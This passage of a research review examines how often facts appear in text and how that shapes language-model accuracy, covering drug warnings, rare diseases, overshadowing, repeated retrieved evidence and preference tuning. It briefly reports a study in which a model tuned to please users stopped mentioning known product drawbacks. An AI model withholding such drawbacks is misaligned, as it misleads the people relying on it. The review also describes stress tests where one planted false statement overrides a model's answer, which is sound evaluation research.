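Rayeed and colleagues started from PrimeKG, a database that lists the diseases each drug treats and the diseases for which it is contraindicated. For each of 574 drugs, they picked three diseases of each kind at random and searched for each disease's name, or an alternative name, in the drug's Wikipedia article and its 40 PubMed abstracts. They also searched the FDA labels of the 472 drugs that had one.

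| Text | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Wikipedia and PubMed | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |
| Whole FDA label | 23.7% | 22.9% | 1.05 |

The odds ratio compares each drug with itself, so the fame of a drug cancels out. Each drug has three indications and three contraindications, which makes nine possible pairs of a benefit and a danger. Because every drug contributes the same number of facts, the study's formula reduces to

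odds ratio = (pairs where the text mentions only the benefit) / (pairs where it mentions only the danger)

In Wikipedia and PubMed combined, the first kind of pair is 2.19 times as common as the second. In the FDA labels, the two are almost equally common, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

The labels show that these dangers are not too obscure for anyone to write about. The search terms do not explain the gap either. Devoting half of the PubMed search to harm raised the share of contraindications found only from 10.2% to 11.4%. PrimeKG lists about three times as many contraindications as indications, so an article might leave some out to stay short. This seems to be part of the reason, since the gap in Wikipedia falls from 14 points among drugs with three to five listed facts of a given kind to under 2 points among those with 13 or more. But contraindications were still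 less likely to appear after a statistical adjustment for list length.

PrimeKG uses "contraindication" loosely. Four annotators read a sample of the sentences that mentioned one and classed 82% to 83% as warnings or precautions and only 10% to 11% as formal prohibitions. Some came from lists of side effects, such as a blood disorder that a drug can cause. Many of these facts would not change what a typical reader should do, so a short article may be right to omit them. The study therefore shows that general prose neglects dangers as a class, but not how often it omits the ones that should change a reader's decision.

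Ciprofloxacin also shows that searching labels for exact disease names can miss contraindications. PrimeKG lists "adult-onset myasthenia gravis", while the boxed warning says only "myasthenia gravis", so the study counts the label as not naming the disease. This presumably happens with other drugs too, and may be one reason why even whole labels appear to mention only 23% of the contraindications.

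### From missing text to wrong answers

Rayeed and colleagues then tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, without giving the models any text to consult. Each question had one correct disease and four random ones, so guessing would score 20%. Between the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and the largest (14 billion), accuracy rose from 31.5% to 49.8% on indications but only from 22.2% to 27.2% on contraindications. Off-label uses, which lack formal approval, fell between the two in both text coverage and accuracy.

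The order fits the idea that models know what people write about, but Wikipedia's coverage accounts for little of the difference. Wikipedia mentions 101 of the 600 indications and 40 of the 600 contraindications. The largest model correctly answered 84% of the questions about those 101 indications but only 40% of those about the 40 contraindications. Its overall score on contraindications implies that it was right on about 26% of those that Wikipedia does not mention. If Wikipedia mentioned contraindications as often as indications, and accuracy within each group stayed the same, that overall score would rise from 27.2% to about 28.6%, closing 1.4 points of the 22.7-point gap.

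This calculation does not rule out textual frequency as the main cause, because one Wikipedia article is a poor measure of a model's whole training text. A drug's uses may appear on thousands of other pages, and a warning at the end of a long list may affect the model less than a use in the first sentence. The questions may also differ in difficulty; for example, what a drug treats can often be guessed from its family.

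Supplying text helped, but less than the study's summary suggests. Rayeed and colleagues gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed, and made the wrong options closely related to the right one. When the passage mentioned the correct disease, accuracy rose by 14.2 points for contraindications and 11.1 for indications. They conclude that models use written safety facts just as well as benefits. But even with the passage, the models answered only 46% of contraindication questions correctly, compared with 88% of indication questions. The passage fixed about a fifth of the contraindication failures and about half of the indication failures. Most of the written facts were warnings, which a model might reasonably not treat as contraindications.

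Rayeed and colleagues propose using the FDA label to answer safety questions. For 135 contraindication questions where the label named the disease, replacing the prose passage with one from the label raised accuracy from 40.0% to 55.8%. For the other 211, accuracy fell by 4.9 points. The average gain over all 346 was 3.2 points, which could be due to chance. Label passages also made answers about indications worse, so a system should use them only for safety questions. It needs to search the whole label, because the "Contraindications" section named only 2.6% of the contraindications.

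The researchers made the test easier by cutting each passage around mentions of the correct disease. A real system could do the same by searching the label for each illness the patient had listed. But if a patient never mentioned having myasthenia gravis, the system would have to read all the warnings and decide which ones to pass on.

The results come from small models and multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model can recognise a fact, not whether it would mention one. The researchers did not count how often the facts appear in any model's training text, though they note that this could be done with OLMo 2, whose developers released its training data. Until someone does, it is plausible that models are less accurate about some facts because little is written about them, but the evidence is only a correlation.

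### Hospital language and web language

*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) provides a direct count for a different kind of medical knowledge, the abbreviations that doctors use in notes, such as "AFIB" for atrial fibrillation. The researchers estimated how many documents in three open training collections used each abbreviation in its medical sense, by searching for it and having GPT-4o check a sample of the results. These estimates had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.72 with the accuracy of the models tested, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for raw counts without the check. Counting the medical sense therefore predicted accuracy better, just as counting pairs of entities did for trivia.

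An abbreviation's frequency in hospital notes was a poor guide to its frequency online. The rank correlation between notes from one hospital and Dolma, one of the three collections, was only 0.15 and not statistically significant. "AVSS", a routine abbreviation meaning no fever and stable vital signs, appeared 10,766 times in the notes but in only about 12 documents in Dolma. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training text is not public, was the one model that answered the question about it correctly.

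Training on more text about a neglected subject seems to fix at least some failures. A medical version of Llama 2 that had trained on notes from one hospital correctly interpreted 84% of the abbreviations tested, which came from those same notes, compared with 61% for the version without medical training. The gain might be smaller for abbreviations from elsewhere, but this comparison is closer to an experiment than the correlations are.

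Jia and colleagues also looked at 12 disputed medical claims. Among documents that took a side on a claim, the share supporting it predicted the models' errors better than the number supporting it. In Dolma, about 46,000 documents supported a link between vaccines and autism, but they made up only 31% of those that took a side. Only about 330 supported magnet therapy for arthritis, but they made up 66%, and none of the three models with known training text denied that claim. Twelve claims are too few to settle the matter. If the pattern holds, a rare correction could have a large effect where little else has been written on the subject, but almost none where the error is popular.

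A separate question is whether text also misrepresents how common diseases are. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), which Jia and colleagues cite, compared co-occurrences of diseases in the Pile, another open training collection, with real-world prevalence. A mismatch would not necessarily mislead a model, because it can learn how common myasthenia gravis is from a single sentence rather than from how often people mention the disease. But it would still have to recall that sentence when it assessed a patient's symptoms.

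### Rare diseases and famous diseases

The most detailed evidence on real-world frequency comes from diagnosis. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models symptoms and other findings from 2,000 published patient records and asked for a ranked list of five possible diseases. They called a disease ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 10 people in a million, and less rare otherwise. Myasthenia gravis is far more common than the ultra-rare diseases. The table shows how often the first suggestion was correct.

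| System | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Search of disease profiles | 31.4% | 25.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, did much better on ultra-rare diseases than the small models. The apparent benefit of reasoning is uncertain because the reasoning version failed to return an answer for some of the harder cases. On the cases that the versions with and without reasoning both answered, reasoning raised the score by only 1.9 points.

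The last row is for a simple program that compares a patient's findings with a database of disease profiles. Jiang and colleagues infer from its success that the language models fail because they don't use the evidence they are given, not because they lacked exposure in training. The comparison does not support this conclusion, because both had the patient's findings but only the program had the profiles that connect findings to diseases. A model that had never read about a disease could not supply that connection. The program's own accuracy is also uncertain, because one person curated most of the patient records and many of the profiles. Stricter controls for this overlap reduce its score on ultra-rare diseases to as little as 5.2%.

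There is better evidence that models can fail to use what they know. In *MOBAYES*, Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) asked a large model to list the typical features of 18 diseases, with probabilities. A separate program then used the list to question simulated patients and update the probability of each disease. The program outperformed the same model acting as the doctor, although all its medical knowledge came from that model. The diseases were not chosen for rarity, so the result does not show that the problem is worse for rare ones.

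Much of the fall in accuracy from about 40% to under 5% is also due to a few famous diseases. The less-rare group has 1,167 records but only 81 diseases, and neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disorder that causes tumours on nerves, accounts for 405 of the records. When each disease counts equally, the small models' accuracy is about 10% on the less-rare group and 1.3% to 4.9% on the ultra-rare group. The decline is then roughly two- to sixfold, rather than about nine- to twenty-fivefold.

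Even that decline may come from how much people write about a disease, since they write more about diseases that affect more patients. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of prevalence from this one by comparing diseases with the same number of records in their collection, and the difference between the groups shrank by only 5%. But the number of records is a weak measure of the amount of training text, and matching individual diseases more closely left only 13 pairs. They also discuss *RareArena* (2026), which found no decline with prevalence but did find a link with the number of PubMed mentions. That study took its cases from published case reports, so it included only rare diseases that somebody had already written about.

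For myasthenia gravis and ciprofloxacin, textual frequency is probably more relevant than prevalence. A model doesn't see patients, so prevalence can affect its knowledge only through what people write. A very rare disease with a large literature could be easier for a model than a fairly common one that few people write about.

Other studies also find that language models do poorly on rare diseases, but do not show whether the cause is how seldom those diseases are written about. *MIMIC-RD* (2026) used hospital notes from 145 patients and found that the best open models missed about 60% of the rare diseases when given the relevant findings. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) found that traditional diagnostic programs were more accurate than language models. To attribute a low score to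 rarity, a study needs to compare common and rare diseases of similar difficulty and count the text about each.

### When rare things get too much text

Text might also make some rare diseases too prominent, because doctors have more reason to publish a case with a surprising diagnosis than another ordinary case of flu. Jia and colleagues found that "GBM", short for glioblastoma, an uncommon brain cancer, appears in its medical sense in about 204,000 documents in Dolma, while "PRN", which means "as needed" in a prescription, appears in about 91,000. In the hospital notes, "PRN" is more than 500 times as common as "GBM". The notes come from a single hospital and these are abbreviations, not diagnoses, but the reversal is large enough to be suggestive.

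Suppose two diseases cause the same symptoms, and the common one has 999 patients for every patient with the rare one. If authors publish ten descriptions of the common disease for every one of the rare disease, a model that followed those proportions would give the rare disease a probability of 9%, when the correct figure is 0.1%. Mentioning the rare disease might still be worthwhile if missing it would be very harmful, but ranking it first or recommending an invasive test for it could easily do more harm than good.

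None of the diagnosis studies above can test for this. Jiang and colleagues used only patients with rare diseases, so suggesting a rare disease to everyone would not lower a model's score. *MIMIC-RD* scored whether models found the rare diseases that patients had, so it also did not count false suggestions. A proper test would use ordinary patients in realistic proportions and record how often a model wrongly suggested each rare disease. If the wrong suggestions tended to be diseases with many case reports per patient, the bias would probably come from the text.

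The same model can suggest rare things too often in some cases and omit them in others, so making it mention them more often in general would reduce the omissions but worsen the over-suggestion.

### Guessing and abstaining

A model that lacks a fact can guess or abstain. Rayeed and colleagues tested this in late 2026 by adding the option "Not enough information to tell" to their harder questions. The results varied greatly between models of similar size. OLMo-2-7B answered 64.0% of the contraindication questions incorrectly and rarely abstained. Granite-3.1-8B abstained on 67.5% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B on 50.7%. Both abstained much less often on indications, at 12.7% and 22.0%, so their abstention partly tracked missing knowledge. When the models did answer, they were still 9 to 28 points less accurate on contraindications than on indications.

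Text that nearly contains the answer can make models more likely to guess. The models abstained, as they should, more often when the passage had no information about the disease than when it mentioned only a broader group of diseases. In the second case, they often picked a related disease instead. This could be dangerous with drug labels, which often have warnings about a broad group, such as liver disease, without listing every disease in it.

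The larger models in Calderon and colleagues' study rarely abstained. Partial answers, refusals and uncheckable answers together made up less than 5% of responses. The instructions asked for only a short answer, which probably encouraged guessing, so the models might be more cautious in ordinary use.

A model's stated confidence gives only limited protection against wrong answers. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the average gap between Qwen2.5-VL-32B's confidence and its accuracy rose from 42 points on less-rare diseases to 73 on ultra-rare ones. The model was still good at giving its correct answers more confidence than its wrong ones, but this hardly helped because only 4.3% of its answers were correct. Even if confidence had ranked the answers perfectly, at most 43% of the most confident tenth would have been correct.

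These rates are for questions that ask for a specific fact. A model can answer a general question accurately without mentioning the fact, so it doesn't have to guess or abstain.

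## Experiments in which common and rare evidence compete

The corpus studies could not control how often facts appeared in training text. In an experiment, researchers can set the frequencies by training a model on a chosen mixture of common and rare facts or by placing a chosen mixture of documents in its context. With both methods, researchers have found that more common evidence can displace a rare fact the model has already seen. It is harder to tell when this is a mistake, because the more common evidence is often right.

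### Competition inside the parameters

Overshadowing occurs when a common fact displaces a rarer, related one in a model's output. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example from OLMo-7B, an open model with public training text. When they asked it for outstanding male nurses, its answer included soccer players and a woman. The rarer combination did appear in the training text, with 5,124 mentions compared with 112,177 for the more common one.

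To test whether the imbalance causes such errors, the researchers fine-tuned several existing models (trained them further) on invented facts in fixed proportions. In one task, most questions asked who is a renowned physicist, a few asked who is not, and the two kinds had different answers. The error rate is how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question, divided by how often it answered the common question correctly. These are the error rates for Llama-2-7B.

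| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Where an event happened | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| A person's gender | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

An ideal pretrained model would not make these errors at any ratio, because in this text the rare answer always follows the rare question. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to over-generalization, in which the model learns a pattern from the many common examples and applies it to the exceptions. In support of this, they found more errors when they increased weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters that encourages simpler patterns.

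Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, then trained models from scratch on random sequences of tokens, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They found that the error rate follows

error rate = α × log(P/P₀)

where P is the number of common examples for each rare one, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. The logarithm means that every doubling of P adds the same amount. In the second row of the table, going from 10:1 to 100:1 adds 23 points, or about 7 points per doubling, and the two values in between are within about a point of that line. The first row fits less well. The formula must also break down at high ratios, since an error rate cannot keep rising forever.

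Constants fitted to the random sequences predicted the errors of models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8.0%. An error of that size would mean predicting 46% or 54% when the true rate is 50%. This result suggests that the relationship does not depend much on the subject matter, at least for artificial facts in controlled proportions. P is hard to count for a real drug warning because people express the same fact in so many ways.

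The 2025 study also found that errors increase when the words that distinguish the rare case make up a smaller part of the question. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description surrounded the word "dead". A model might likewise overlook a single mention of myasthenia gravis in a patient's long message, though one example with an older model is weak evidence for this.

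Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models make more of these errors, but the evidence is weaker. In the 2024 study's tests on random sequences, the Pythia models' average error rate was 77.3% at 160 million parameters, 78.4% at 1.4 billion and 82.1% at 2.8 billion, but at a ratio of 100:1 the smallest model did slightly worse than the largest. None of the models trained in either study had more than 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to current systems, which have learned nearly all the rare Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

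Overshadowing depends on how often a fact appears relative to competing facts, whereas Kandpal and colleagues counted documents without considering competing facts. A fact that appears in 5,000 documents could still be overshadowed by one that appears in 100,000. This could happen to a drug warning if far more pages describe the drug's ordinary uses.

### Amplifying the overshadowed words

The 2025 study proposes a way to reduce overshadowing without retraining, called CoDA. It hides parts of the question in turn and checks whether the model's predictions stay much the same. If they do, the hidden words had little influence and may be overshadowed. CoDA then scores each possible next word by

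log p(word | full question) − log p(word | question with those words hidden)

For example, when asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Suppose a model gives Bengio a probability of 40% and a suitable African researcher 10%, and that hiding the word "African" changes these to 50% and 1%. The ratios of the original probabilities to the new ones are 0.8 and 10, so CoDA picks the African researcher. It normally considers only words with at least a hundredth of the top word's probability, since a large ratio could otherwise make it pick a nearly impossible word.

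On the researchers' own set of overshadowed facts, CoDA raised accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral-7B, but both models were still wrong more than half the time. CoDA also raised accuracy by 15 to 18 points on questions where a passage contradicted what the model had learned. The method helped less as the imbalance grew.

CoDA can only amplify information that is in the question. If a patient asks about ciprofloxacin and mentions having myasthenia gravis, CoDA might restore the influence of those words, but not if the patient leaves out the condition.

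### How much a majority should count

In a prompt, the rare evidence may be one document that contradicts several others. Following the majority is rational if the sources are independent and equally reliable, but documents that repeat the same claim are often neither.

Suppose three websites state that a drug is safe for some group of patients, and one report states that it is not. Each website is right 65% of the time and the report is right 85% of the time. Before reading any of them, we consider the two possibilities equally likely. A source that is right with probability r multiplies the odds of its claim by r/(1 − r), which is 1.86 for a website and 5.67 for the report. If the websites are independent, their combined factor is 1.86³, or about 6.4. This is slightly more than 5.67, so the websites have a 53% chance of being right and the report has a 47% chance.

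If the websites all copied one article, they count as one source, so the odds are 5.67 to 1.86 and the report has a 75% chance of being right. Twenty copies would give the same result, but twenty independent websites would lower the chance to about 1 in 42,000.

Real sources are often somewhere in between. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence three agreeing reports provide when each is right 65% of the time and all three partly depend on one underlying source. The last column of the table applies their values to the example.

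| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Chance that the single report is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3 | 47% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 66% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 72% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 75% |

Even a modest correlation between reports is enough to change which side is more likely to be right. But counting every group of related reports as one would be wrong, because partly independent reports add some evidence.

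Shao and colleagues tested whether models can do this calculation by giving four models 2,976 problems with six reports from two sources. The prompt stated the reliability and correlation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost exactly matched the correct weights. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement at every level, counting three copies as 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the initial probabilities.

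Telling Haiku to count each source only once improved its answers when the reports were copies but made them worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol were nearly perfect without this instruction, but with it their typical error was about 21 percentage points when the reports were independent.

The strongest models can evidently weigh dependent evidence when given the numbers, but ordinary documents seldom state how reliable they are or where their information came from. A model may also recognise a better source and still not use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record 99% to 100% of the time, but swapping the sources' records moved their answers by at most 4 points.

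### When the same evidence appears several times

In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) studied repetition with real web text. The paper introduces GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 passages from Google searches. Naphade first recorded a model's answer without documents, then added opposing passages and noted whether the answer flipped. These passages either came from different web pages or paraphrased a single passage.

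| Model | Flipped by distinct passages | Flipped by paraphrases | Distinct passages needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns are averages over the answers that flipped. Distinct passages flipped answers faster, but paraphrases eventually flipped more answers in all four models.

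This does not quite show that paraphrases are more persuasive than the same number of distinct passages. A typical GroupQA question has fewer than five passages on each side, while paraphrases could be added up to the limit of ten, so some of the difference may come from the amount of text. The distinct passages also varied in quality. The models that labelled them rated three quarters as weak, and one of the paper's examples of evidence is just an entry from a list of references. But a model that found paraphrases only as persuasive as distinct passages would still be giving them too much weight, because rewording a passage adds almost no evidence.

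When the context began with one passage on each side, models changed their answers less often. Distinct passages also became more influential than paraphrases for Llama-3.1-70B, though smaller models sometimes still responded more to paraphrases. Naphade suggests deliberately retrieving dissenting documents, which would probably help with drug warnings too.

Asking a model to explain itself is a poor way to detect the problem. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right document for only 26% of the questions.

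*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross and van der Vegt, 2026) found that duplicates and paraphrases did not significantly improve the correctness of answers. This is compatible with GroupQA, because repetition can change an answer without making it more accurate. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models judged false reports about invented people, whom they could not have known about beforehand, and could reply that they were unsure. The model phi4 called a claim true 33% of the time after one report and 96% of the time after three identical copies. For Gemini Pro, the figure rose from 11% after one report to 59% after three identical copies and 100% after three reports with different wording.

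### Credible sources against repeated ones

An official drug label might outweigh a contrary claim that is repeated more often if models gave extra weight to the label's source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the source matters to 13 open models, using two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. Most of the models gave the most weight to government sources, then newspapers, then individual people and social media users.

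They next put one government table against a claim from social media, and presented the claim in three ways:

- Two identical tables from two different users shifted the models' preference towards social media by an average of 33.9 points.
- Two identical tables from the same user shifted it by 30.0 points.
- One table that named both users shifted it by 6.2 points.

Repeating the text therefore had about five times the effect of naming a second source. In both versions with a repeated table, all 13 models favoured the social media claim over the government one. If a retrieval system fetches two copies of a mistaken post and one copy of the FDA's label, models like these could easily follow the post.

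An instruction to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources. They tried this on only one small model, and all the experiments used multiple-choice questions with short tables, so it is unclear how well the method would work on long web pages.

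### One document against several

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one correct answer has fewer supporting documents than another. The test used 200 questions with two correct answers each, taken from RAMDocs, the paper's collection of questions with conflicting documents. For example, the year Michael Jordan was born is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. One answer always had a single supporting document, while the other had one, two or three. All the documents were accurate and relevant, and a response counted as correct only if it included both answers.

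When Llama-3.3-70B read all the documents in one prompt, its accuracy fell by up to 8% as more documents supported the second answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the model dropping the answer with less support. This is plausible, but the extra documents also made the prompt longer, and the score does not show which answer was missing. Adding irrelevant documents in a separate test would distinguish the effect of more supporting documents from the effect of a longer prompt.

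The fall on RAMDocs is fairly small compared with the shifts in the repetition experiments. The two answers did not contradict each other, so the model could include both, and the imbalance never exceeded three to one. Extending the trend to nineteen to one would be a guess.

Wang and colleagues address this problem by having a separate copy of the model read each document. Another copy, the aggregator, combines their answers, and the readers can revise them over up to three rounds. The method reduced the loss from imbalance because no reader is shown how many documents support the other answer. On the full RAMDocs collection, which also contains misinformation and irrelevant pages, it raised Llama's accuracy only from 32.6% to 34.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 20.6% to 26.4%. It also needs many more calls to the model.

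### Grouping records by source

Another remedy is to remove the imbalance before the model reads anything. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented 160 words of evidence from a single source either as one record or as four records of 40 words. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, even though the words and their order were the same. When the 160 words came from four different sources, merging them into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points. Both effects appeared in all four models and in both sets of claims.

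Some of the effect probably came from the extra headings and labels that four records need. In a stricter control, both versions had six slots, the same labels and the same total length, and only the number of slots containing the evidence changed. The version with evidence in four slots still had more influence in all 16 comparisons, but the differences were smaller, at 0.6 to 13.3 points, and four of them could have been due to chance.

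The effect can also reverse. Liu and colleagues wrote four passages in different styles that restated one product's marketing claims. Splitting these into four records increased their influence by 10 to 27 points in three models but reduced it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. Order sometimes mattered more than grouping. When Qwen3-8B read evidence from four independent sources, separating it increased its influence by 41 points in one order and reduced it by 50 in the reverse order. Developers would therefore have to test grouping on the model they use.

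Liu and colleagues propose grouping records by source, deleting exact copies, keeping any complementary details and giving the model one record per group. Medical reviewers already do something similar. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that give too much credit to several reports of the same trial, cites the Cochrane Handbook, a guide to systematic reviews. The handbook tells reviewers to link multiple reports of one study but keep the useful information from each.

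Identifying which records share a source is the difficult part. Liu and colleagues supplied the source groups in their main experiments. When they tried to recover the groups automatically, methods that look for matching text missed all the rewritten marketing passages, but a method that compares meaning found them. Comparing meaning can also wrongly group two independent reports of the same side effect, because they may look very similar. Merging those reports would discard some of the evidence that the side effect is real.

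### When one document is enough

One document can sometimes be enough to change a model's answer. In *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers kept the number of documents the same and edited one statement to support a wrong answer. They counted how often a model adopted that answer to a question it had answered correctly without documents. Under one set of instructions, the model had to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and under another it could rely on its own knowledge.

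On a set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer about 20% of the time under the first instruction and 8% under the second, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 16% and 6% of the time. On medical exam questions in English, the rates were similar, at 21% and 10% for GPT-5.6 and 19% and 8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These results show that a single statement can override what a recent model has learned, though they do not measure the effect of the number of statements on each side. This would be useful if the statement were a true and little-known warning, but an instruction to trust documents also makes a model accept false statements. In a separate test on two small models, Zhou and colleagues found that the stricter instruction increased harmful changes by 14.0 and 9.7 points, without clear evidence that it produced more corrections. A system that must notice rare warnings therefore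 needs some way to judge whether a warning is credible.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an error from an outside source more often if it matches a wrong answer they already considered likely. Common claims may therefore have two advantages, because they appear often in both the training text and the retrieved documents.

### Numbers and stakes

Most of these experiments vary how many times a claim appears, but not how much depends on it. Mistakes about a birth year, a fictional building's budget and a disputed fact about caffeine all count equally. *RAG-Stress* gives a harmless mistake and a fatal one the same score, even on its medical questions.

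When deciding whether to include decision-critical evidence, a model should consider how much the evidence would matter if true, as well as how likely it is to be true. The earlier warning for 1 reader in 1,000 had a benefit of 5 units per reader and a burden of 0.1. If the warning has only a 10% chance of being true, its benefit is still 0.5 units, or five times its burden. It is worth including unless that chance falls below 2%. So even when a model is right to believe the majority, it may still need to include the dissenting report and describe it as uncertain.

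Forced-choice experiments cannot detect this mistake because they make the model pick one side. *RAMDocs* comes closer because it requires both answers, but its questions are about ambiguous names, so neither answer is uncertain or especially important. Scoring whether a model acknowledges a conflict would need other measures. Leaving a report out of a long summary is also a different failure from choosing the wrong answer.

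Researchers could test whether the stakes affect a model's answers by giving it nineteen documents that call a drug safe and one that reports a side effect. The side effect would be a mild rash in one version and respiratory failure in the other, while the number of documents, their length and the credibility of their sources stayed the same. If the model mentioned both side effects equally often, it would be responding to the number of documents and not to the severity of the side effect. If it mentioned respiratory failure much more often, its answers would depend at least partly on severity.

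## What changes when a model is preference-tuned

No published study appears to count the rare warnings in a model's answers before and after preference tuning. Many studies compare models before and after tuning, but nearly all of them measure how varied the answers are, in tasks such as writing poems or simulating survey responses. Variety usually falls, though often much of the loss happens before preference tuning begins. The closest substitute for such a count is an experiment with a simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where a model trained to satisfy its users became much less likely to report a product's known drawbacks.

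### Variety at each stage of training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then by RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from each version. The RLHF version's summaries were much more alike in wording and overall meaning. They were also better, even for news articles, which the model had not been trained to summarise.

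A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. It is probably the closest of the three to measuring facts, but it may miss an omitted warning, because a summary without the warning doesn't contradict one that includes it. Kirk and colleagues also saw no meaningful loss of variety when the models followed general instructions, although their measures were less reliable for such long answers.

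Kirk and colleagues found that variety fell further when they increased β, which conflicts with the theory. In the formula for the ideal tuned model, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model and should preserve more variety. Real training may therefore end up some way from the optimum the formula describes.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by Tulu-3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at several stages of its training. They scored variety from 0% to 100% using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The score was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimization, a form of preference tuning. Each of the two stages roughly halved the variety, so comparing the pretrained model with the finished one would overstate the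 effect of preference tuning. The pattern may differ in other models, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite work in which some model families lost the most variety in supervised fine-tuning and others in direct preference optimization.

### How strong typicality bias is

To estimate typicality bias, α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that addressed the same question and had equal correctness ratings, and tested whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality as the average log probability per token under a pretrained model. They estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both ±0.07.

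In the Bradley-Terry formula, an α of 0.57 means that raters would choose an answer about 60% of the time if its tokens were on average twice as probable as those of the alternative. A single warning changes the average much less. If a 200-token answer has an average log probability of −1 per token, adding a 20-token warning that averages −2 lowers the average for the whole answer by 0.09 and the reward by 0.052. Raters would then choose the version without the warning 51.3% of the time.

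Such a small bias could still matter if the KL penalty is weak. With β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues normally used, a gap of 0.052 multiplies the odds against the warning by 2.8. A warning that initially appeared in 10% of answers would then appear in 3.8%, unless raters valued it enough to offset the bias.

Some of the measured α may reflect differences in quality rather than bias. The answers in each pair matched on correctness, but the more typical one may also have been clearer or better organised, which would have given raters good reason to prefer it.

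### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt restores part of the variety a model loses in preference tuning. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each. In creative writing, this gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as prompting for one answer at a time. After direct preference optimization, Tulu-3 kept 66.8% of the pretrained model's variety with this method, compared with 23.8% with ordinary prompting.

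The method also works for simple facts. When asked repeatedly to name a US state, models kept choosing the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a collection of training text. On 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, the method covered more of the correct answers, and nearly all its answers were still correct.

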